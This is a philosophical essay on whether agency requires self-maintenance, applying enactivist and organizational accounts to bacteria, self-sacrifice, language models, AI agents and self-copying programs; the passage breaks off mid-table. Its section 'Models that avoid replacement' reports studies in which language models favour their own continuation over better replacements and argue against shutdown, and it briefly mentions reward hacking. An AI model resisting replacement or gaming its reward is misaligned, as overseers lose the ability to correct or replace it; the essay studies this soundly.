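One can test the requirement by imagining an astronomer who cannot be damaged and needs no food, sleep or repair. She has waited centuries for a comet that will pass only once, and she misses it because she looks away. She seems to have failed at something she cared about, although her existence was never in danger.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that human deliberation and values depend on our being mortal. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, replies that they depend on opportunities being scarce. Opportunities are scarce in Ferrero's sense if choosing one path closes off another for good and nothing can replace the lost option. An immortal could still have something to lose, because she could face such choices forever and her losses would accumulate. A mortal might face no such choices if she had time to try every option in any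 order and could recover from every mistake.

Ferrero's argument is about mortality, which is not quite the same as self-maintenance. An organism that fed itself forever would be immortal but would still have to maintain itself. The argument also applies to self-maintenance, though, because the comet passes only once whether or not the astronomer has to eat.

*Life is Precious Because it is Precarious* (2017) states the opposing view, which traces even the more refined norms back to precariousness. A defender of that view can say that we have given an indestructible person an ordinary mortal's curiosity without asking where it would come from. It may also be that only her body is indestructible, and that her interest in comets would fade if she stopped pursuing it. Beer and Di Paolo distinguish an individual's fragility from that of its processes, so her processes could be fragile even if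 she is not.

This second reply fails if we suppose that her interest never fades either, because she would still miss the comet. The reply about origins is more serious, but it concerns only how caring arises. It may well be true that in nature only precarious beings come to care about anything, but it doesn't follow that caring consists in being precarious. The objection that physics forbids indestructible bodies doesn't help either, since she only has to last without working at it, as a robot does. The example therefore counts against the claim that agency without self-maintenance is inconceivable. It doesn't show that anyone could build such an agent, because we simply stipulated that the astronomer cares.

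### Dying for someone else

A parent who runs back into a burning house to save a child and dies there has clearly acted, and so has a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others.

Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that an agent must be a self-maintaining system, as the parent and the soldier both were until they died, though not every action has to serve survival. This answer protects the claim that agents must maintain themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with clause 2.2 of the 2009 definition, which requires an action to help maintain some of the agent's own processes. Lying down on a grenade maintains none of the soldier's processes, so on a strict reading the soldier's last and most deliberate act was not an action, even though the soldier was an agent.

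Self-sacrifice is hard to explain as self-maintenance even if the self includes habits and social norms. A parent who dies protecting her child might uphold the commitments that make up her way of life, but her death ends those commitments too. If she dies without knowing whether the child escaped, success can make no difference to her afterwards. Treating the family or the platoon as the self-maintaining system may explain why such norms exist, but it attributes the action to the group rather than to the soldier who jumped.

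The best reply is that self-maintenance gives a being the capacity to care, and it can then care about things other than itself. This is plausible, but it weakens much of the central argument, whose third step was that something is at stake for a system only if it must keep producing itself. If the child's life can be at stake for the parent, self-maintenance no longer explains which norms she has, only how she became able to have any. A critic can then ask whether learning or something else could produce the same capacity.

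### Bacteria that burst

Some bacteria make colicins, toxins that kill closely related competitors. A cell has to burst to release them, which kills the cell but benefits its clonemates.

Such sacrifice is easiest to explain if only a few cells die. Granato and Foster (2020), in *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, found conditions in which most cells die. They used two fluorescent markers to distinguish *E. coli* cells that burst by their own programme from those killed by a rival's toxin. When they added a DNA-damaging toxin from another strain, about 85 per cent of the cells burst to release their own toxin.

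A defender could say that the colony is the agent, as with ants. That is less convincing here, because a single *E. coli* cell can feed, grow and found a new colony, which a worker ant cannot do. A defender could also argue, as Saborido, Mossio and Moreno did for sperm, that the behaviour has a function in an organization that extends over generations. But the simplest reply is that bursting is not an action. The cell is an agent when it swims towards food, but a mechanism inside it can destroy it without the cell being the agent of that, much as a person is not the agent of a tremor.

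This reply holds, and the rival accounts give little reason to reject it. Bursting involves no learning from outcomes, so it does not meet Butlin's condition. It also does not look much like the cheetah's pursuit, because a cell that has burst cannot try another route. The case does, however, refute the stronger claim that everything an organism is built to do helps to maintain it.

### How much of this is about the word "agent"

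Biologists and philosophers apply the word "agent" to very different things, and some of the disagreement comes from this. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes a range of concepts that the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes, from anything whose movement has an internal source to a being whose activity expresses a prior intention. The organizational account counts *E. coli* as an agent but not the Atari program, while Butlin's counts the program but probably not *E. coli*. The two sides could still agree on how both the bacterium and the program work.

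Dennett has made a related objection to autopoiesis, that it predicts nothing in biology that earlier theorists had not already understood. In *Reply to Commentaries* (2011), the philosopher Evan Thompson, who wrote *The Embodied Mind* with Varela and Eleanor Rosch, points out that traditional cell theory does not explain what organization makes a cell an individual. Autopoiesis does address this, and chemists guided by it made micelles, tiny clusters of molecules, that catalyse their own formation. This is a good defence of autopoiesis as a theory of cells, but it gives less support to a theory of agency, because the experiments would have had the same results whether or not anyone considered cells agents.

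DiFrisco and Gawne extend the charge to biological agency in general. *Biological agency* calls it a concept without a research programme and rejects the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that such a claim would need strong proof but objects that their criticism is too broad. The organizational account, at least, does not make that claim, because closure of constraints is a proposal about mechanisms.

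We can find out what is left of the dispute by dropping the word and looking at the experiments that each account suggests:

- For the organizational account, experimenters would interfere with a system's self-production and see whether its behaviour changes, as Egbert and colleagues did when they poisoned their simulated bacteria.
- For the ecological account, they would block the usual route to a goal and see whether the system finds another.
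- For accounts based on learning and planning, they could use what psychologists call outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the rat presses less before it has had the chance to learn that pressing now brings something it dislikes.

These experiments measure different properties, and a system can have one without the others. If the dispute is only over which property to call "agency", it is about wording, and Dung's approach of scoring several properties separately avoids it.

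Two disagreements would remain even if both sides used the word "agent" in the same way. One is about the effects of self-production. Defenders of self-maintenance could predict that a system that does not produce itself will always cope badly with dangers that its designers did not anticipate and its training did not cover. This prediction could be false, and Egbert and colleagues' simulations give it only limited support, because much of the useful behaviour did not depend on self-production.

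The other is about value, and whether anything can be good or bad for the Atari program. Two people could disagree about this even if they agreed on every experiment and on how to use the word "agent", and more data about the program may not settle it. *Living systems* describes a similar split over organisms. On one reading, living systems do what they do without goals, choices or norms. On the enactive reading, we know from our own lives that this leaves something out.

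## Why language models and AI agents are said to fail the conditions

*Transforming Agency* (published in a journal in 2025, preprint revised in March 2026) tests language models against the three conditions of the 2009 definition: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two completely and the third in part.

A language model takes a text, calculates a probability for each word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are often parts of words.) During training, engineers give it the start of a sentence, such as "Elephants don't play", and compare its probabilities with the word that really followed, here "chess". The usual measure of error is:

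loss = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the right word. An algorithm then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The formula is the same as Friston's surprisal, but an organism that keeps getting into surprising states may die, whereas a high loss only leads to changes in the model's parameters.

### Individuality

It is hard to say which part of a running language model would be the individual agent. *Transforming Agency* considers the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware that runs them. The operations produce more text, but that text does not rebuild the operations or the hardware.

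Unlike a bare language model, the agents of late 2026 keep notes in files, read them in later sessions and use tools such as web browsers and programming consoles. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs instead. They also say that a model's activity does not directly affect it. That is hard to maintain about an agent that keeps notes, because what it writes in one session changes what it does in later ones.

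An AI agent's notes do not repair the processor it runs on. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) observes that a data centre's equipment and staff maintain the flow of energy, which plays no role in the AI's decisions. Customers pay for a popular model, so its answers indirectly help pay for its electricity, but a vending machine's sales also help pay for its electricity. Engineers could let an agent monitor and pay for its own power, and *OpenLife* (2026) pursues language-model agents that contribute to their own continued existence. Such an agent would still depend on people to make its chips.

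### Normativity

Language models are said to have no norms of their own because they are not precarious and their loss function is external (step 4 of the central argument). As further evidence, *Transforming Agency* points out that ChatGPT can often find mistakes in an earlier answer when asked, but otherwise continues without detecting them.

That evidence is now out of date. Developers train models to check their reasoning as they go, and a coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries another fix without being asked.

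Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria come from the system itself. They argue that language models fail on both counts, the first because they cannot evaluate their outputs without an external signal. This is a poor reason to deny that a coding agent evaluates its work, since a cook who tastes the soup also relies on an external signal. Their claim about the criteria is stronger, because even when the agent notices that a test has failed, somebody else decided that the program should pass it.

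### Interactional asymmetry

An agent must also be the source of its actions. *Transforming Agency* describes language models as fundamentally reactive. A prompt starts the model, and its parameters and some randomness then determine the output. It has no internal state from which an action could begin. But each word it adds becomes part of its next input, so it can change the course of its later output, and memory, planning and tools increase this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore consider the failure only partial.

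In Equation 3 of the 2009 definition, an agent's own state S determines how it modulates its interaction with its surroundings. A chatbot that forgets everything between conversations has no lasting S, but in an agent with a memory file, S includes the file. If the agent writes itself a note to check a certain log before every change, the same request will have a different effect the next day. Such an agent has a lasting state and isn't purely reactive, even though its parameters are frozen.

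Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) note in *Incorporating Machine-Others* that these interactions still require human prompting. This matters less than it seems to, because one model can prompt another, and an employee who spends a week on a job her manager assigned is the source of what she does that week.

*Transforming Agency* also warned that small errors can add up when nobody catches them. If each step of a task has a 98 per cent chance of going right and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 50-step task succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that finds and repairs its own mistakes. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27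 hours. Barandiaran and Almendros had asked whether a system could complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency, and by their own criteria the answer now appears to be yes.

### The interlocutor automaton

Barandiaran and Almendros reject the label "stochastic parrot" for language models, partly because parrots are living agents and partly because the label underrates what the models can do. Their own term is "interlocutor automaton".

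An automaton carries out operations without human intervention but does not define its own identity or norms, so it has only engineering autonomy. An operation is a sequence of events that an outsider can interpret as leading to some end state, whereas an agent defines its own actions. The neutral term "task" covers both. For example, translating a letter is an operation when a machine does it and an action when a human translator does.

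A language model is an "interlocutor" in two senses, because it can hold a conversation and it also acts as a go-between for people and the enormous body of writing it learned from. *Transforming Agency* calls it a "library-that-talks". The model is "purpose-structured" because people wrote those texts for their own purposes, which gives its output the structure of purposeful speech. It is "purpose-bounded" because further training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable. But it is not purposeful, and the user supplies much of what is missing, as someone does when imagining a conversation with an absent friend.

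Cuffari and colleagues apply the same description to models with memory and tools. This description was easier to defend when chatbots lost track of the conversation or repeated themselves, because their behavior seemed to show a lack of purpose. An AI agent that revises its plan for hours until its program works does not behave that way, and it would probably qualify as an agent under functional accounts of agency. The case for denying that it has purposes now rests only on the claim about where its norms come from.

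Barandiaran and Almendros do not rule out agency in a different digital system. They also suggest that the lack of agency may be an intended safety feature, because a system able to create its own norms could revolt as well as accept commands.

### Jaeger's three differences

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, makes an objection that applies to all algorithms, not just language models. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) identifies three differences between organisms and algorithms.

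Organisms manufacture themselves, and their primary goal, staying alive, comes from that activity. Other people provide an algorithm's instructions, data and target.

Organisms are also embodied in a way that computers are not. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, whereas a cell's software, in Jaeger's terms, makes the hardware that runs it. Genes specify the sequence of amino acids in an enzyme, but the chain works only after it has folded into shape. Folding is a physical process that no gene encodes and that depends on conditions the whole cell maintains. The finished enzymes then help to copy and read the genes.

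Finally, organisms live in a "large world" and algorithms in a "small world", a distinction Jaeger takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Every problem in a small world has a defined starting point and target, and a finite set of computations that might connect them. In a large world, information is scarce and sometimes misleading, and an organism has to work out what is relevant before it can solve anything.

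AI agents in 2026 still differ from organisms in self-manufacture and embodiment, just as the chatbots of 2023 did. Anyone with access to an algorithm can store it, erase it and reload a copy, and it will work as well as before. The claim about small worlds is weaker. Jaeger writes that a purely syntactic construct contains no double-entendres. But *Transforming Agency*, which largely shares his view of agency, reports that language models can explain jokes, though with notable limitations. Users also give agents vague requests, and the agents must work out which of thousands of files matter. Their input always arrives in a fixed format, but so do the signals that reach a brain.

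### Agency and capability

Jaeger also considers it extremely unlikely that anyone will develop artificial general intelligence within the current algorithmic framework, and predicts that if it ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory. Of the seven elements in his definition of general intelligence, he thinks algorithms can manage reasoning, problem solving and some learning, but not common sense, setting their own goals, coping with ambiguity or finding new ways to represent what they know.

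Part of this forecast is true by definition. If general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, and only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, then no language model will ever have general intelligence, whatever else it can do. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes whether general intelligence requires internally generated goals as one of the most contested questions in the field. One can also deny that these systems are agents without doubting their ability. Heylighen, for example, says that language models have no inherent values but calls their intelligence remarkable.

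The rest of the forecast is testable, and the mathematical results of 2026 count against it. The LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Some of this fits Jaeger's view, since he had listed intricate proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people.

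But a proof is well defined only in that a checker can tell whether each step is correct. The rules do not determine which of the unlimited possible definitions and intermediate results are worth trying. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), discussed a counterexample found with the AI model Fable and noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Whatever produced it had to favour promising possibilities over hopeless ones, which is very close to the judgment of relevance that Jaeger reserves for organisms.

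However, people had already posed the problems in djbinder's count. On the podcast Brain Inspired in July 2026, Jaeger discussed the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Solving other people's problems does not refute that claim. But the claim is much narrower than the original forecast, and it would be refuted if a system given no particular question produced mathematics that mathematicians found important.

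The proofs do not show that the systems are agents either. On the organizational account, no level of performance could show that, because agency depends on how a system persists.

### Agency borrowed from designers

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that when a machine appears to be an agent, the agency belongs to the people who made it. In their view, the agency is extrinsic if the AI's creator is the one who judges whether its actions succeeded.

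Machines sometimes pursue things their makers did not want, which is a difficulty for the claim that their goals are borrowed. In reward hacking, which Heylighen also discusses, a program finds a loophole that earns its reward without achieving what the designers intended. "Borrowed" is the wrong word for the program's apparent goal in this case, because nobody had that goal. It doesn't follow that the goal is the program's own, since a loaf that fails to rise is also not what the baker wanted, and a loaf has no goals.

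Soto and Sonnenschein also require a living system to have a history. Organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas flames arise spontaneously. By this standard, a bacterium that chemists assembled molecule by molecule would not be alive, even if it fed, repaired itself and swam exactly like other bacteria. A condition of self-maintenance alone would more plausibly count this bacterium as alive, and it would exclude current AI just as well.

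### Evolution also works from outside

Organisms did not choose their basic goals. Some theories of motivation explain reward by the body's need to keep variables such as temperature within limits. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these theories rely on evolution to explain where the limits and drives came from. If evolution can give an animal real goals that it did not choose, perhaps training can do the same for a model.

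Heylighen accepts much of the comparison. An internal mechanism makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they do the work of natural selection in advance. Reinforcement learning likewise keeps successful responses and weakens unsuccessful ones.

According to Heylighen, natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, whereas developers and users select AI systems for usefulness. He therefore credits AI with "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values". Domestic animals complicate this contrast, because breeders have selected sheepdogs for usefulness over many generations, yet a sheepdog's urge to herd is its own.

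*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues instead that training changes numbers on a machine that already exists, whereas an embryo builds itself. This is a better reply because it does not depend on who or what did the selecting. A sheepdog's body, for example, has to keep rebuilding itself even though people selected its traits.

The objection from evolution therefore defeats one of the two main reasons *Transforming Agency* gives for denying that language models are agents. An external loss function cannot by itself show that a model has no norms, because natural selection was external too. Barandiaran and colleagues had already accepted in 2009 that an agent can adopt norms from outside. The argument has to rest on the fact that a model is not precarious, meaning that it does not fall apart when it fails, as a starving dog does.

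### Learning from whole courses of action

Reinforcement learning, as in Butlin's Atari example, evaluates behaviour by its consequences over time. Rafiee and Sutton see this as an important part of what enactivists mean by normativity.

Some writers contrast reinforcement learning with language models, which they say learn mainly by imitating human text. That contrast has become less sharp because developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on long chains of reasoning, rewarding the chains that work better, as *Transforming Agency* describes. So at least some language models have learned from whole courses of action.

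Rafiee and Sutton concede that the reward still comes from outside. Some programs reduce this dependence by rewarding themselves for learning progress, such as getting better at predicting what will happen, and others construct new goals from their own experience. Rafiee and Sutton say that no system has full autonomy in the enactive sense. They also ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates. Learned competence is the most interesting of these because a program that keeps learning can lose old skills, so an agent that practised to keep its skills would be maintaining something it could lose.

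### Models that avoid replacement

Some language models already behave as though their own continuation mattered. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios about whether to replace one AI system with another. The replacement always had better average test scores, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model considered every scenario twice, once in the role of the system already in use and once in the role of the replacement. The self-preservation rate is:

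SPR = (scenarios in which the model favours itself in both roles) / (all scenarios)

A model that judged only by the scores would give the same advice in both roles, so its rate would be zero. Rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. As the existing system, models often cited switching costs that the scenario did not mention, but as the replacement they dismissed the same costs. More reasoning reduced the effect. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 85.6 per cent to 41.6 per cent when its reasoning mode was on.

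A capable system might avoid shutdown just to finish its task, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. This standard explanation does not involve an intrinsic norm. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* calls such avoidance a calculation about survival, as opposed to an organism's inherent drive to survive.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies and judged their evidence for self-preservation positive but weak. One study tested 16 models under threat of shutdown and made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal, so the models may only have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study looked for subtler strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

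Training examples can directly produce self-preserving behaviour in language models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving because shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios, and another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation scored 8 because the model openly argued against shutdown, though it did not refuse or deceive anyone.

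The role reversal is the best reason not to count this as an intrinsic norm. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, the parameters were the same in both roles, and a few words in the prompt determined which system the model defended, much as a barrister argues for whichever side hires her. Verbal instructions cannot make a bacterium work for the survival of a different bacterium instead of its own.

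Other reasons for discounting the behaviour are less fair. Its origin in training isn't enough, since evolution gave people their fear of falling and the fear is still theirs. The model may seek to continue only as a means to something else, but that isn't enough either, since a seriously ill mother may want to live mainly so that she can bring up her children.

The tradition's deeper reason is that switching a model off does not destroy it the way starvation destroys a bacterium, because its owners can store the file and start it again. This position is consistent, but it means that no behaviour could count as evidence that a language model has a norm of its own. Anyone who thinks behaviour reveals goals will find that unreasonable, and further behavioural tests will not settle the disagreement.

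The tests matter for safety whichever side is right. Heylighen infers that because AI systems have no inherent values, people need not worry about these systems wanting to dominate them. That inference is hasty, because a model with nothing at stake can still advise its owners to keep it when a better one is available.

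## Whether self-maintaining organization must be physical or could exist in software

A language model's file survives a power cut intact, but some patterns inside running programs are much more fragile. The ring in the 1974 model leaks and closes again, and a glider breaks up when it meets certain other cells. If such patterns really maintain themselves, software could meet the tradition's main condition for agency without chemistry, but if they only represent self-maintenance, no program could meet it.

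### Storms, sums and gliders

The philosopher John Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use the remark to distinguish simulating a process, which reproduces its formal structure, from realizing it. By the same reasoning, a simulated bacterium eats nothing and has no membrane. Searle allowed that a machine could think, but he thought it would need causal powers equivalent to those of a brain, and that running a program was not enough.

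The argument works for rain, which has to be water, but not for everything. A simulated calculation is a real calculation, and two programs playing chess are playing a real game, because calculating and playing chess consist of the right relations between steps. Anything that reproduces those relations is calculating or playing chess.

Bianchini (2023), in *Autopoiesis of the artificial*, gives a reason to think that self-maintenance, like chess, does not depend on a particular material. The definition of autopoiesis specifies relations between processes but no material, so an autopoietic machine could be made of something artificial with the same relations. Bianchini finds that most artificial systems lack the essential features of autopoiesis, but thinks they could have them.

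However, these are relations of production, and it is debatable whether the parts of a simulated cell produce anything. An enzyme makes a molecule, whereas in the simulation a processor changes one stored number because of another. A defender of software can answer that an enzyme doesn't make the molecule by itself either. It steers a reaction that the laws of physics already allow, much as a stored number steers the processor. This reply is fair and fits the idea of a constraint quite well.

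The glider is a better test than a simulated cell because it doesn't simulate anything. Its grid cells are states of a computer's memory, and when it breaks up, a real pattern ends. Searle's remark therefore does not apply to it.

Bishop and Nasuto also argue that to describe a machine as computing, somebody has to decide which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends and what its states stand for, because the physical facts do not settle these choices. If they are right, a glider in the Game of Life is an individual only for someone who reads the computer's memory as a grid, and it fails the condition of individuality. They aim this argument at theories of consciousness, and it is only partly convincing for gliders. Which memory locations affect which others is a physical fact, and an engineer who had never heard of the Game of Life could discover it by changing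 one location and watching the rest. But neighbouring cells on the grid may be far apart on the chip, so the glider's compact shape does depend on how we choose to display it.

### Three things "metabolism" can mean

The philosopher Margaret Boden considered a bolder claim, that creatures that exist only in computers could literally be alive. The biologist Tom Ray believed this was true of the strings of code in Tierra, a virtual world where they copy themselves and compete for memory. Some strings lost their copying instructions and survived by using those of other strings. Ray and Christopher Langton, who launched artificial life as a field, argued that organization is what makes something alive. They also argued that virtual creatures are physical enough to count as alive, since they run on computers that need power.

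Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, replied that this depends on what we mean by metabolism, and distinguished three senses:

1. **Energy dependence.** The system exists only as long as it has a supply of energy.
2. **An energy budget for behaviour.** Each individual has its own store of energy, which it spends by acting. When the store runs out and the individual can't refill it, its activity ends. This sense takes the body for granted.
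3. **An energy budget for the body as well.** The individual also uses energy and matter to build and maintain itself.

Virtual creatures depend on energy, because they vanish when the computer loses power. They do not have an energy budget, even if the program gives each of them an energy score, because the score is not energy. Real robots can have an energy budget. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, that interrupted what they were doing to recharge their batteries, as some household robots do. But neither the tortoises nor these household robots build their own bodies, so they lack metabolism in the biological sense.

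Boden's most detailed example is the 1990s computer game *Creatures*. Its characters, called norns, have a simulated biochemistry of 255 chemicals, with reactions that stand for digestion, poisoning and immunity. Each norn has a small neural network that starts with 1,000 neurons and changes with experience. Boden accepts that norns really learn, but denies that they really eat or metabolize, because there is no glucose in the computer.

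Boden does not require the chemistry to be like ours, so an artificial organism with an exotic biochemistry could be alive. She rejects the suggestion that we drop metabolism from the definition of life, because biology has given us no reason to do so and has, if anything, confirmed how central metabolism is. That is a good answer about the word "life", but it does not settle whether software could be an agent. Boden also rejects Maturana and Varela's view that all living things are cognitive systems, so in her view something can be alive without having a mind. Someone who thinks that agents need not be alive can accept her whole argument and still ask whether a program might have something to lose.

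### Why energy and matter might be essential

Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* that action in the simplest organisms is itself metabolic, so a model that leaves out energy and matter leaves out what connects action with self-maintenance.

Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, illustrate the connection with the pumps in a cell's membrane. The cell has to pump ions out, or water would flow in and burst it. Pumping ions against their natural direction of flow takes work. That work depends on a chain of reactions inside the cell, and those reactions continue only because the pumps keep the cell from bursting.

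Suppose a cell produces 100 units of usable energy an hour and uses 60 to replace worn-out molecules and 40 to run its pumps. If its surroundings change so that pumping takes 55 units, only 45 are left for repairs. Repair and pumping compete because they draw on the same supply, without anyone having to arrange it. In a simulation, acting competes with self-repair only if the programmer writes a rule to make them compete, and the programmer can delete that rule.

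Moreno and colleagues complain that most artificial models study either interaction or self-construction, but not both. Robots interact with their surroundings but do not build themselves, while most simulated chemical networks build themselves but do very little. They also see a difficulty in designing an autonomous system. If people specify every detail, either the system's actions do not change what it is, or they do, and it is no longer just what people designed. The builder therefore has to set up suitable conditions and let the system form itself. Moreno and colleagues would be willing to call the result alive and would then treat its artificial origin as secondary.

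This is a strong argument against simulated cells, though it may not show that matter itself is essential. The important condition seems to be that acting unavoidably uses resources the system also needs to maintain itself. A program on rented computers meets this condition, since each step uses electricity that somebody has to pay for. An AI agent working in the world is therefore a better candidate than a simulated bacterium, even though the bacterium imitates life more closely.

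### Can a program contain the circle?

Robert Rosen had a more fundamental objection to programs. He argued that closure to efficient causation, in which a system makes everything that acts within it, cannot be computed. His model of an organism has three mappings:

f: A → B

Φ: B → f

β: f → Φ

Here f is metabolism, which turns raw materials A into products B. Repair, Φ, uses those products to make more f, and β makes more Φ. The system itself supplies β from what it already produces. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), the system has to produce and maintain its efficient causes materially.

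These mappings form a circle, because we cannot specify any of them without the others. Rosen thought that a program has to build each item from items it already has, and so could imitate parts of an organism but never contain the circle.

But computers can handle some circular definitions. The equation x = 1 + x/2 defines x in terms of itself. If a program starts with x = 0 and keeps feeding the result back in, it gets 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the solution, 2. Critics have tried to do something similar for Rosen's circle. Chu and Ho challenged his argument in 2006, and in 2009 Mossio and collaborators published equations meant to express closure to efficient causation in a computable form.

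Rubin and colleagues defended Rosen in August 2026. They cite Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, who objected that several critics had replaced Rosen's definitions with looser ones. They themselves object that the 2009 model's equations do not match Rosen's scheme and that the model allows computations that never finish. They argue that if every computation has to finish, the model runs into the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rubin and colleagues say that checking whether all the causal loops of an arbitrary system will close in a finite time is the same kind of problem.

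The difficulty with this argument is that Turing's proof only rules out a single method that works for every program. We can often tell whether a particular program will stop. Given a finite list of constraints and what each depends on, a simple program can also check whether they form a closed set, as one can by hand for Montévil and Mossio's five constraints. An organism does not have to solve the general problem either, since it only has to keep its own loops going. And a computation can be useful without ever finishing. Traffic-light software, for example, is supposed to run indefinitely, and this is not taken to make it uncomputable. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists widely accept the broader notion of computability, and they describe their conclusions as provisional.

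Their example from biology is protein folding, which Jaeger also cites because it depends on the whole cell. They point out that AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein shapes, does not match laboratory results perfectly and had to learn from a large database of measured shapes. But an imperfect prediction is not evidence that something is uncomputable. Weather forecasts are also imperfect and rely on measurements.

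The most useful part of the paper separates three things that people mean when they say that life is not computable:

- No algorithm can generate an organism's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms can describe an organism completely.
- Computer models may be accurate but still fail to explain life and mind.

Rosen made the first two claims. Maturana, Varela and most enactivists mainly defend the third, which is the most plausible and is compatible with a perfect simulation.

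Whether closure is computable matters less for artificial agency than it might seem. If the critics are right and a program can compute Rosen's circle, computing it would not give the program closure, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. Even if Rosen was right that no program can compute it, a machine might still have closure, provided its physical parts maintained one another as a cell's do. For any actual machine, the question is what makes and maintains its parts, as the word "materially" in *A Matter of Time*'s definition suggests.

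### What keeps a deployed agent running

The question of whether self-maintaining organization must be physical is easy to ask about an AI agent. For example, an agent might start on a timer, read its notes, send them to a language model, act through software tools and write new notes before it stops.

| What the agent needs | What it is for | Who maintains it | What the agent contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
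| Weights (the model's parameters) | They determine which words are likely to come next | The company that trained the model | Nothing |
| Scheduler | It wakes the agent | Software developers | It may be able to change the interval |
| Memory files | They carry plans and facts from one session to the next | The agent, on disks that other people look after | It writes and revises them |
| Servers | They run the model and the tools | Data-centre staff and manufacturers | Nothing |
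| Power | It keeps the servers running | Electricity companies | Nothing directly |
| Payment | It buys all of the above | A user, employer or researcher | Whatever it earns |

The memory files come closest to closure. Suppose one file contains the agent's working rules and another its description of itself, and the agent uses each to guide how it rewrites the other. Each file is then a fairly stable structure that helps to produce the other, and together they look like a very small closed set. But they are not precarious, because they will stay on the disk unchanged even if the agent never runs again.

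Everything else in the table depends on people. For the weights and the servers, which the agent uses constantly but does nothing to maintain, the chain of dependence leaves the system immediately. For power, it leaves one step later, at payment.

An agent that earned its own money could pay for its power, but this would close only part of the gap. Most people also depend on others for their food, but their bodies turn that food into their own enzymes and muscles. Electricity is like the food, because the agent uses it up, while the weights and processors that do the work are more like the enzymes and muscles, and buying a new processor is not the same as making one. However, a part can belong to a body that didn't make it. A transplanted kidney began in someone else's body, and it becomes part of the patient because her body now keeps it alive.

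A richer agent might hire technicians to look after its servers. Its decisions would then affect whether the servers lasted, but the technicians would carry out the last step of every repair. By Montévil and Mossio's definitions, the servers would depend on the agent only indirectly, and closure requires direct dependence. The agent's own activity would have to repair or replace its processors, storage and weights. Because these parts would also have to fail without that work, an engineer building such an agent might have to start by making them less durable.

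Another way to close the chain is to draw a larger boundary that includes the company, its staff and its data centres. That larger system does much more to maintain itself, but the agent is one component of it, as a ribosome is of a cell. Any goals that came from the system's self-maintenance would belong to the company rather than to the agent.

### Programs that copy themselves

A different line of research starts with random code and no agent. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with random 64-byte programs in a very simple language that lets a program overwrite its own text. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them, ran the result and separated the halves. The setup did not reward programs for anything they did. Even so, programs that copied themselves over their partners appeared and soon filled the soup. This happened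 within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

This looks like life starting by itself. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group at Google, casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that interaction gradually builds simple programs into complex ones. In the earlier work, the researchers knew that a self-copying program had emerged only once it had taken over, so the follow-up introduces a test for individual programs. The researchers run a program next to random text, take the copy it makes, run that next to new random text, and continue for five rounds. After several such chains, they count how many of the program's 64 bytes have reliably survived, and a score of 48 or more counts as self-replication.

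With this test they could compare the soup with blind search:

| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
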